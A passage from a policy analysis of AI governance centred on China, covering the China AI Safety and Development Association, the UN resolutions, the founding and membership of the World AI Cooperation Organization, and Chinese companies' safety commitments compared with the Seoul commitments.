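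The association's connection to the government is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, and AI Frontiers reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, publicly confirmed this. Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government, if any, supervises it. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts "development" before "safety". The English name reverses the order, which may reflect what each audience wants to hear.

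The association seems to have changed little by 2026. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) names the same eight founders, still describes the association as a "collaborative network" and mentions no staff, budget or testing powers. The article covers a workshop the association held during the World AI Conference in July. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from the UK, the US, Singapore and South Korea, all of which belong to the institute network that does not include China.

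The institutions around it have changed more. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the analyst Paul Triolo describes a division of labour in which the Shanghai laboratory builds tools for testing advanced models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and what the standards should be. But the laboratory also develops its own models, so it could be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally require companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release.

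### Dialogues and state-backed organisations

Some of the same people meet Western colleagues in less official settings. Yao is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which Chinese and Western experts issue joint statements on extreme risks. In Oxford in October 2023, they called coordinated global action "critical" to prevent unacceptable risks to humanity. The signers do not negotiate for their governments, so they can be blunter than diplomats, but no government has to act on what they sign.

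A similar group advised on *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the product of a scientific meeting in May 2026. Five of its 14 steering committee members work in China and took part as individuals. The five include Yao, Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI. Much of the scientific contact between the two camps therefore depends on a small group of people, who could lose their access if relations worsened or their own governments stopped tolerating the contact.

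Concordia AI is the clearest example of a Chinese safety group outside the state. It has brought Bengio together with the heads of Chinese laboratories at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and it runs a platform that monitors frontier-model risks. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia also works closely with state-backed institutions. In 2025, it and the Shanghai laboratory wrote a framework for managing frontier risks, and the two published an analysis of Chinese and foreign models based on it. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used testing software from the UK's safety institute for that work.

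Other organisations are formally non-governmental or international but have strong state backing. The World Internet Conference, which began as a meeting run by China's internet regulator, became an international organisation in 2022, with headquarters in Beijing. World Internet Conference (2026) names the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, and China's national computer emergency centre among its founders. The GSMA's founding role gives the conference some claim to be more than a Chinese agency.

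The World Internet Conference has a similar mixture in its work on AI, according to its *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). A Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of the leads, and the members include Alibaba, CAICT and China's three large state-owned telecommunications companies. The organisation has begun drafting a series of annual reports on frontier AI safety. These may prove useful, but their writers appear to have no guarantee of independence from the convening organisation comparable to the one published for the International AI Safety Report.

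### Whether Chinese experts only speak for the state

Chinese experts' warnings that people could lose control of AI mostly came before official positions on the danger, which suggests that the experts were not only repeating those positions. Singer and colleagues trace the concern among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. In 2021, a government advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms asking developers to keep AI under human control. Leading Chinese academics signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. In July 2024, Yao told the Shanghai conference that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

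Communist Party leaders called for an AI safety supervision system that same month, but did not specify the risks it should cover. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi Jinping's first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically came two years later, in his July 2026 speech to the Shanghai conference.

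This order of events does not show that the experts persuaded Xi. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers another explanation, that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and took it more seriously once they approached the frontier and China wanted to lead internationally. Arcesati doubts that Xi meant by "loss of control" what Western safety researchers mean. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that many academic debates in China seem to have limited influence on policy.

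Visitors to the 2026 conference disagreed about how much official thinking had changed. Triolo called Xi's comments on safety "groundbreaking". Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same collection, reported that people close to the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information, and that Chinese laboratories gave little priority to loss of control.

Chinese experts also disagree with one another. In contrast to Yao's warning, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

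These experts are therefore more than mouthpieces, though that description fits the association better than its members. The association presents itself as China's representative abroad, and when Fu introduced it in 2025, she defended open-source models, a Chinese strength, against Bengio's warnings about them. Its members have raised ideas at home before officials did, but on a question where the leadership had no settled view. None of these examples shows an expert opposing a policy the Party had already chosen.

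### What the final texts took from Western civil society

Western civil society is freer to criticise, but it also has few clear successes in the texts. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Delhi declaration. Hickok and colleagues credit it with recognising multistakeholderism and promoting wider access to AI, but find that it neglects human rights and has no way to track whether governments keep their voluntary promises. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that digital rights groups complained that the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots recommendations such as independent oversight.

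Hickok and colleagues also argue that outside groups helped bring equity and inclusion into the summits. This is plausible, but India's government wanted those themes too, so the declaration cannot show whose pressure mattered.

The International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts in its 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, after what they describe as extensive consultation. They expect other assessments, including the work of the UN's scientific panel, to cover the wider concerns. The decision makes scientific sense, but rights groups clearly lost space for several of their main issues in the best-known assessment to come out of the summits.

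The strongest evidence of influence comes from METR, a technical non-profit whose idea of company safety frameworks went into the Seoul commitments. Companies probably accepted the idea more easily because it let them set their own limits. Rights groups in Delhi asked for independent oversight, which would take away some of that control, and no company or host government was ready to adopt it.

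## China's case for rules made by states, at the UN and in Shanghai

China objects that too few governments take part in decisions at Western-led forums, whereas campaigners at the AI summits complained that governments kept too many decisions to themselves. Chinese officials propose to move rule-making to the United Nations, where all 193 member states have a seat. In July 2026 China also launched its own organisation in Shanghai, outside the UN system, which is harder to reconcile with the UN proposal than Chinese diplomats suggest.

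### The argument from equality

China's argument starts from the principle behind Xi Jinping's doctrine of cyber sovereignty, that states are legally equal whatever their size, wealth or political system. AI affects all of them, including the many that have no leading developer, so each has a claim to help write the rules, and only the UN includes them all. Seven governments or sixteen companies may write a sensible rule, but on this view they have no authority to write it for everyone else.

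The facts about representation largely support the complaint. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General compared seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), belonged to none. The state newspaper *Economic Daily* made the same argument in November 2026, calling global governance badly fragmented and developing countries seriously under-represented.

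The step from representation to legitimacy is harder to defend. Giving every state an equal vote does not give every person an equal voice, because Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. A government that allows no opposition also votes on behalf of the people it silences. The usual Chinese answer, which will not satisfy supporters of multistakeholder governance, is that each country chooses its own political system and outsiders should respect that choice.

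China's argument is strongest for rules that affect countries that had no part in writing them, such as technical standards that determine which products can be sold abroad. It is weaker against a pledge like the one in Seoul, which applied only to the companies that chose to sign it.

### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad. The G7 issued the Hiroshima code twelve days later, and the Bletchley summit opened two days after that. China had therefore published its position before either Western-led process produced its main text.

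In the Initiative, a short list of principles, China asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that anyone supplying AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. China also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, technological monopolies, and one-sided measures that disrupt supply chains. The day before China released the Initiative, the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips. China was therefore arguing from the start about access to technology as well as about who writes the rules.

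China welcomed companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to join governments and international organisations in promoting AI governance. Towards the end of the text, it also encouraged stakeholders of many kinds to take an active part in building international consensus. The Chinese version uses 多利益攸关方, the full term for "multistakeholder" that official texts tend to avoid. In the same passage, China called for full respect for differences between countries' policies, so the consensus still has to leave each government free to set its own.

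In the Initiative, China also asked developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to keep AI under human control. It did not propose a way for developers or civil organisations to vote on rules or challenge them.

In 2023, China said it supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on creating an international body to govern AI.

### The Action Plan and Xi's 2026 speech

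Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, describes the Chinese plan as a thirteen-point road map covering safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Basu notes that China calls the UN the "main channel" for building a fair system of global governance and refers explicitly to the Global Digital Compact.

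The last of the thirteen points deals with participants other than governments. China supports governance platforms that many kinds of organisation can join, and encourages AI companies from different countries to learn from one another about applications, ethics and safety. As in the Initiative, China does not give companies a share in the final decision.

Xi set out the position again on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) and its accompanying governmental meeting. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official summary of his speech from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists four proposals. Countries should encourage open-source AI and innovation; keep AI secure through laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; let AI reflect the values of different civilisations; and practise "true multilateralism" and agree on a global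 framework "at an early date".

Companies appear in this summary mainly as beneficiaries of AI. Xi wanted "all sectors and businesses" to gain from the technology, and praised China's domestic mix of "an efficient market and a well-functioning government". Countries are to align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Apart from a general offer to "work with all parties", the ministry doesn't mention research bodies or the public taking part in governance. A summary of a speech inevitably omits things, so this doesn't prove that China has dropped the broader language of 2023.

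The wording on the UN also softened, from "main channel" to "important role" in the summary of Xi's speech. One adjective is weak evidence on its own, but Xi celebrated the founding of a separate organisation in the same speech.

Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, almost certainly a reference to American export controls, and warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries fall behind. Both remarks were likely to appeal to the governments China most wants on its side, those that cannot buy or build enough computing power.

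### The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

The United States and China each led a resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. Governments adopted both by consensus, and both are non-binding and exclude military uses. China co-sponsored the American text and the United States supported the Chinese one, so the resolutions do not represent rival blocs. But the two countries chose different subjects and gave people outside government different roles.

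The American-led text, resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Governments used it to invite the private sector, civil society, the media, academia, technical communities and individuals to help develop and support approaches to regulation and governance. This invitation is substantial because it covers the design of the rules. Governments also called on member states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with international human rights law.

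The Assembly's text invites stakeholders to act "within their respective roles and responsibilities", wording very close to a phrase that governments have disputed since the 2005 internet summit in Tunis. Although the United States led the drafting, the Assembly did not specify whether a company or a campaign group shares in a decision or only contributes to it, so China could co-sponsor the text without giving up its own reading.

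The Chinese-led text, resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024, is about capacity-building, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and research. It is addressed mainly to member states, the UN system and "the international community". Other stakeholders appear chiefly as partners who can train people, share knowledge or invest. Basu says the resolution connects AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty.

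The Chinese-led text calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Developing countries can read this as a request for affordable technology. For China, it is also an objection to restrictions on its companies and on the chips they buy. The United States accepted the phrase, presumably because it names no country and does not require anyone to lift a particular restriction.

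The two resolutions therefore differ less than the two models do. Under the American-led text, outsiders may help shape rules, while under the Chinese-led text they mostly help deliver assistance. Governments alone negotiated and adopted both texts.

### The Group of Friends

After the July resolution, China set up the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it co-chairs with Zambia. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of governments that share an interest in a subject. It has no formal powers and cannot adopt rules, but its members can hold events, compare positions and prepare for negotiations.

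The group, which Basu puts at 80 countries and UN entities, first met in December 2024, five months after the Assembly adopted the July 2024 resolution. It therefore seems to have formed after the resolution, although Basu says that the group tabled it. The group is better understood as a way for China to keep the support it had gathered for the resolution.

With Zambia as co-chair, China can present capacity-building as a joint project with an African country that has no AI industry to promote. Joining China's Friends Group requires less agreement about rules than joining Japan's, because China's group formed around a subject on which many developing countries wanted help, while Japan's formed around a text that the G7 had already written.

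According to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, plans for an organisation in Shanghai accelerated after the group's two chairs, China and Zambia, promoted capacity-building at UN headquarters in New York.

### From a proposal to 38 members

Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day he presented the Action Plan. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join. China had not yet published a charter.

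In June 2026 the Chinese government told a press conference in Beijing that it was speeding up work to establish the organisation. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, described the organisation as a step by China "to practice multilateralism" and a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, just under a year after Li's proposal.

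Eight more countries signed within about two weeks. According to an official notice reproduced by Fudan University, Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven on 31 July, mostly through ambassadors in Beijing. The table uses the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, counts Russia as an Asian member.

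| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and Southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
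| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the standing committee of China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement.

The signatories include countries that hold competitive elections, such as Brazil, South Africa and Senegal, and others that do not, such as Belarus and Laos. But they are not representative of the world as a whole. No G7 or EU country had signed by the end of July. Neither had India, Nigeria or Mexico, whose absence is more awkward for an organisation that presents itself as responding to the needs of the Global South. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony on 17 July, but Thailand did not sign that month.

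SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members contain nearly half the world's land and people. The population figure looks high, because the share is nearer two-fifths in ordinary population statistics. China alone accounts for more than a third of the members' population.

Like Serbia, several other members work with Western-aligned groups. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam are in Japan's Friends Group. These governments evidently did not see signing in Shanghai as a choice between China and the West.

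### What the members agreed to

The agreement is public. According to SESEC, it gives decisions to a Council and their execution to a Secretariat. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and any state may apply to join the organisation. SESEC wrote in August 2026 that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentions a voting rule in its account of the agreement. If the Council decides by majority, the many small members could in principle outvote China. If it decides by consensus, any member, including China, could block a proposal. Weighting votes by financial contribution would favour whichever government pays most.

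According to SESEC, the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state and any intergovernmental organisation. SESEC lists no such status for companies, universities or civil society groups. That would make WAICO narrower than the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which companies can join. Company engineers and academics may still take part through working groups or national delegations, but a government or the Council would have to admit them.

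The law professor Magliveras (2026) quotes Article 2 of the agreement, under which members aim to develop AI in a "human-centric" way that makes it available to all, expand international cooperation, and create an open and fair environment for the technology. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds that the organisation is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

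SESEC names three priorities for the work. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, which includes industrial cooperation and open-source projects. The third is support for the UN, including the Global Digital Compact. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) gives a more technical list of functions: harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

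In 2025 Ma described guidelines as the first task. A year later the emphasis had moved to training and supply. Cao and Sun reported that in November the foreign ministry said it wanted to get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation with the Global South. So far, WAICO looks more like a development agency with an interest in standards than a regulator, since none of these accounts mentions a duty on developers to test their models, a limit on dangerous capabilities or a procedure for checking compliance.

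That emphasis may suit most of its members. A country without a frontier developer gains little from an agreement on how to test frontier models, but it can use trained staff and cheap computing immediately. At the launch, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office.

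China itself made the most specific offers at the launch. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If China divides the training places evenly among the 130 or so developing countries, each will get seven or eight a year. Because these offers come from one government, China can change or withdraw them without a Council's approval.

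### An organisation outside the UN

After three years of arguing that the UN is the right place to govern AI, China founded an organisation that, as Caixin Global puts it, operates outside the UN system. If rules made by a few countries lack legitimacy, this 38-member body has the same problem as the G7, though to a smaller degree, because most of the world's states belong to neither.

Chinese officials answer that WAICO supports the UN and does not compete with it. The agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the organisation lists supporting the UN among its priorities. Membership is open to every state, unlike the G7, which no country can join by signing a treaty. China can also argue that a forum for practical help does not need universal membership, unlike a body that makes rules for the whole world.

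The answer is reasonable as long as WAICO keeps to training and cooperation. It becomes less convincing if the organisation starts writing guidelines or harmonising standards. In that case, 38 governments would be making rules that companies and customers in other countries might have to follow, which China objects to when other groups of states do it.

The ITU offers some precedent for an outside body moving closer to the UN. It began as a separate treaty organisation in 1865 and became a UN agency only after the Second World War. UN members can make a similar arrangement with an existing organisation, which keeps its own membership and budget. Such an arrangement would take WAICO some way towards the UN-based institution that China proposed in 2023, but WAICO's published priorities refer only to supporting the UN.

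Starting outside the UN had advantages for China. In the General Assembly, the United States and its allies could have bargained over the new body's mandate, location and budget, and the talks could have lasted for years. In Shanghai, China could propose the organisation, host the signing and secure the headquarters within twelve months. The governments that signed may have had some influence on the text, but those most likely to object did not take part in the negotiations.

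António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and spoke at the conference's opening the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative Xi launched in 2023. Guterres also said that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

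The UN head's visit was very useful to China because he publicly treated WAICO as compatible with the UN. But describing WAICO as a natural development of a Chinese policy falls short of recognising it as the place to make global rules. His demand that every nation have a seat also applies to WAICO, which most nations have not joined. Xinhua, as China's state news agency, also had good reason to choose his warmest remarks.

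Caixin Global's longer summary of the speech supports this. Guterres praised China's open-source models, but he also described the UN's own plans, including a capacity-building network of more than 20 countries, including China, and a proposed global AI development fund. He asked for mutually recognised standards on testing, risk and liability, based on international law. WAICO's members could contribute to all of this, but the work overlaps heavily with their own, and a small ministry in Lesotho or Togo may struggle to send people to both the UN and WAICO.

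### Experts in the halls, governments at the signing table

The organisation was launched alongside WAIC, a large conference and trade fair that Shanghai has held since 2018. The 2026 edition ran from 17 to 20 July. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, the 1,568 experts who came included 432 foreign guest speakers and 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal. The government's list of outcomes includes industrial deals and new technology as well as diplomacy.

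Foreign scientists therefore have plenty of opportunity to speak in Shanghai, and Chinese companies have a good reason to pay for a stand. Governments agree the governance texts separately. Ministers and other government representatives signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, the day before the conference opened, so its main diplomatic result was already settled when hundreds of experts arrived to discuss AI governance.

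China also issued a Chair's Statement for the conference and the high-level meeting. Diplomatic hosts often use such statements when they want a written result without negotiating each sentence. The chair publishes the statement in its own name, and other participants do not have to sign it or accept its wording. China's statement can show what it wanted the meeting to conclude, but is poor evidence that the representatives of 102 countries and international organisations agreed.

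This arrangement follows the state-centred model closely. Companies and researchers supply knowledge, technology and an audience, while governments decide what to sign. An expert who wants to change the outcome has to persuade an official beforehand. That can happen. Chinese experts had talked publicly about losing control of AI for years before Xi did, but outsiders cannot easily tell whose advice officials took.

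### State control and a seat for poorer countries

Basu, the most direct critic of this approach, argues that China sees AI governance as a way of "entrenching state control, rather than safeguarding individual liberties", and wants global institutions to reflect the norms it enforces at home. He expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among friendly governments and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Thirty-eight members would hold about a fifth of the General Assembly's votes.

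The forecast is plausible, although G7 and EU governments also coordinate before UN meetings, and a group that includes Brazil, Iran and Georgia will not often vote together. Basu himself doubts that China has won over the Global South. In May 2026 he wrote that developing countries had not backed China's proposed new institutions, even though many used its products and attended its seminars. Two months later, most of the governments that signed were from developing countries, so that observation is out of date. His broader doubt may still be justified, because a government can join for the training without adopting Chinese ideas about censorship.

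The best reply to Basu is that WAICO gives developing countries a place they do not have elsewhere. No African or Latin American state belongs to the G7, and the OECD consists mostly of rich countries. A Zambian official can help decide what WAICO does, but Zambia could only endorse a finished text in the Hiroshima process.

However, the Western-led institutions are not entirely closed, since Brazil, Senegal and Serbia already belong to the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI. A seat on the Council is also worth less if one member is far ahead of the others. SESEC points out that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, compares the organisation to the Belt and Road programme, and leaves open whether it will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. If China pays for the Secretariat, trains the officials and supplies the models, the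 other members may rarely have the knowledge or the inclination to vote against it.

European specialists are also divided. In a collection of views published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, the economist Alicia García Herrero reads Xi's message as showing an intention to dominate the next phase of AI. Another contributor suggests that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese and other models. WAICO has not yet announced a testing standard, but even a modest one could reach many people, because many of its members are likely to use Chinese open-source models.

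Basu's most concrete worry is about those models. A Chinese company's chatbot might refuse to discuss the right to protest wherever it is used, so a customer in Nairobi would be subject to rules written in Beijing. Under China's 2023 Initiative, suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, so Kenya's government could insist on a model that discusses the right to protest. But a government that wanted more censorship could insist on that too, and its citizens would have no standing in WAICO to object.

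## Safety commitments by Chinese companies under state guidance

China wants governments to make the international rules for AI, but at home it also relies on promises by companies. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed six AI Safety Commitments. A company that breaks these commitments faces no legal penalty, as with the Seoul commitments seven months earlier. Most Seoul signers, however, made their promises at the request of foreign governments, while the Chinese companies made theirs through an industry alliance that their own government guides.

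### The alliance, its secretariat and the signers

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an industry consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT, the think tank under the same ministry, drafted the companies' safety commitments and released them through the alliance, according to its report on how Chinese industry manages AI risks, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT also runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. The signers describe these state-drafted commitments as "industry self-regulation", and CAICT doesn't explain what changes, if any, the companies made to its draft.

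The companies include most of China's leading AI developers. China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists them by their legal names:

- the technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance
- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- the older AI firms iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
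- the security company 360
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned.

The English copy translates some company names literally, which makes it easy to misread. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Once these names are recognised, all three Chinese companies that accepted the Seoul commitments can be found on the list.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers of the Seoul pledge had approached Chinese companies before that summit. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since the wording is similar and in places identical. In his view, China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before accepting the international one, because a policy with Chinese roots has more lasting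 legitimacy at home.

Singer hoped that more of the 17 Chinese companies that signed the domestic pledge would follow Zhipu in signing the Seoul commitments. Only MiniMax and 01.AI did, so most of the companies have made the domestic pledge instead of the international one.

### The promises beside the Seoul text

Both sets of companies promise to test their models, disclose risks and put someone in charge of safety. The last row of the table shows the main difference.

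| Subject | Chinese safety commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by simulated attack | Specialists attack models before each release or update | Companies test frontier models for severe threats |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework and report on how the company follows it |
| Internal safety organisation | Name a safety leader and set up specialised teams | Assign responsibilities and resources, and review them |
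| Data security | Detect tampering with training data; encrypt user data and restrict access | No comparable detail |
| Infrastructure security | Run regular intrusion tests and prepare for emergencies | Protect model weights from theft |
| Open-source safeguards | Take "appropriate safety measures" | No specific promise |
| Thresholds for stopping | Set "realistic safety risk baselines"; no duty to stop | Set risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them |

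The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul threshold is the "baseline". Companies promise to set 符合实际需求的安全风险基线 ("safety risk baselines that match actual needs"). Each company decides what it needs, and the text doesn't specify what happens when a model fails to meet the baseline, so a company could fix the problem, add a warning or release the model anyway. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments also choose their own thresholds, but they promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds.

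The Chinese promises are more specific on other subjects. Signers promise to look for data poisoning, the planting of corrupted material in a model's training data, and to respond to security incidents with clear lines of responsibility. The line on open-source models fills an obvious gap in the Seoul text, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. But the "appropriate" measures it calls for could range from removing dangerous abilities to adding a licence that forbids misuse.

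The two groups' commitments also cover different failures. Chinese signers promise to prioritize testing how large models perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, so their commitments cover a model that gives patients bad advice. The Seoul commitments mainly concern rarer and much larger harms, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

### Why there is no duty to stop

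Singer attributes the missing thresholds to economic concerns. China wants AI to strengthen its economy, and its government was still trying to reassure technology companies after the regulatory crackdown of the COVID years. A rule that might stop a company from developing its best model would have undermined that effort.

The companies present their commitments as a way to use safety "to support high-quality development". The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that Chinese leaders had expressed concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority was innovation to drive growth. CAICT describes a worldwide shift in attention from large-scale risks to practical ones that hold back the use of AI in industry.

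The Chinese government was, however, willing to restrict AI companies in other ways. Providers of generative AI services must complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Some of the assessment is political. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample test questions that one of the bodies behind a state safety standard helped to write. Among other things, the questions test whether a model's answers identify advocating human rights as a potential threat to state power. Ten of the 17 signers contributed to the standards, which took effect in November 2025. The government was therefore willing to block a chatbot's release for political reasons, but it left companies to decide what to do about a model with dangerous technical abilities.

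CAICT may worry less about some of those abilities. According to Concordia AI, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025. This could explain why a CAICT text has no threshold for loss of control. It can't explain the lack of a threshold for cyberattacks, since CAICT rated two Chinese coding models as high risk in the same month. The ranking also came eleven months after the commitments, so it may not reflect what the drafters thought in 2024.

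Other documents with state backing do include red lines. The 2025 risk framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI sets them for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. AI Frontiers reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), to which CAICT belongs, called at its founding for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Neither text requires a company to stop anything. Chinese institutions thus seem to accept thresholds in principle, but probably find them harder to accept when they would restrict a particular developer.

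CAICT's own report gives the subject little attention. It summarises the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release and leaves out the duty to stop. It later advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept. The report uses Alibaba's procedures as an example of ordinary compliance, but its example for frontier risk is OpenAI's framework. CAICT apparently had no Chinese example that it preferred, even though 17 Chinese companies had promised a year earlier to set baselines.

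Singer is probably right that the priority given to growth kept thresholds out of the Chinese text, but commercial competition might have produced the same result without government influence. Companies in any country have their own reasons to avoid a duty to stop, as the later retreat by leading Seoul signers suggests.

### The July 2025 update

CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, began to follow up on the commitments within three months. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT asked signers to describe their safety teams, test data and other measures by 15 March 2025. CAICT also encouraged them to explain how they evaluate risk and pointed to the frameworks of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as references.

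On 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu and representatives of three other institutions presented an expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five promises stayed essentially the same. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, including sharing good practice and training people to use AI.

The sixth promise, on research into frontier risks, changed most. In the 2024 version, companies undertook to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in robots. The 2025 version drops that phrase and the references to agents and robots, and instead commits companies to study how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations and to help prevent this. The revision gives more attention to misuse and less to loss of control. It includes no duty to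 stop work, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that it still doesn't define the frontier risks it covers.

The update led to a dispute about DeepSeek. Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". They treated compliance as a key sign of how seriously Chinese developers take safety, so the absence looked like a retreat. A critic called the article highly misleading, arguing that the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had recently disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

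The members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, launched the new version of the framework. CAICT's announcement lists no company signers, so DeepSeek did not miss a signing. CAICT said it would work with the companies that had signed to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. The framework is more than a work plan, since it contains seven promises in the same form as the original six and describes them as a "code of conduct".

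DeepSeek probably disclosed its practices, but this is hard to confirm because CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies that it says made disclosures in July 2025. Concordia AI reports that the list of signers had by then grown from 17 to 22, adding the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment company ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. If all 18 companies were signers, they included at least 13 of the original 17.

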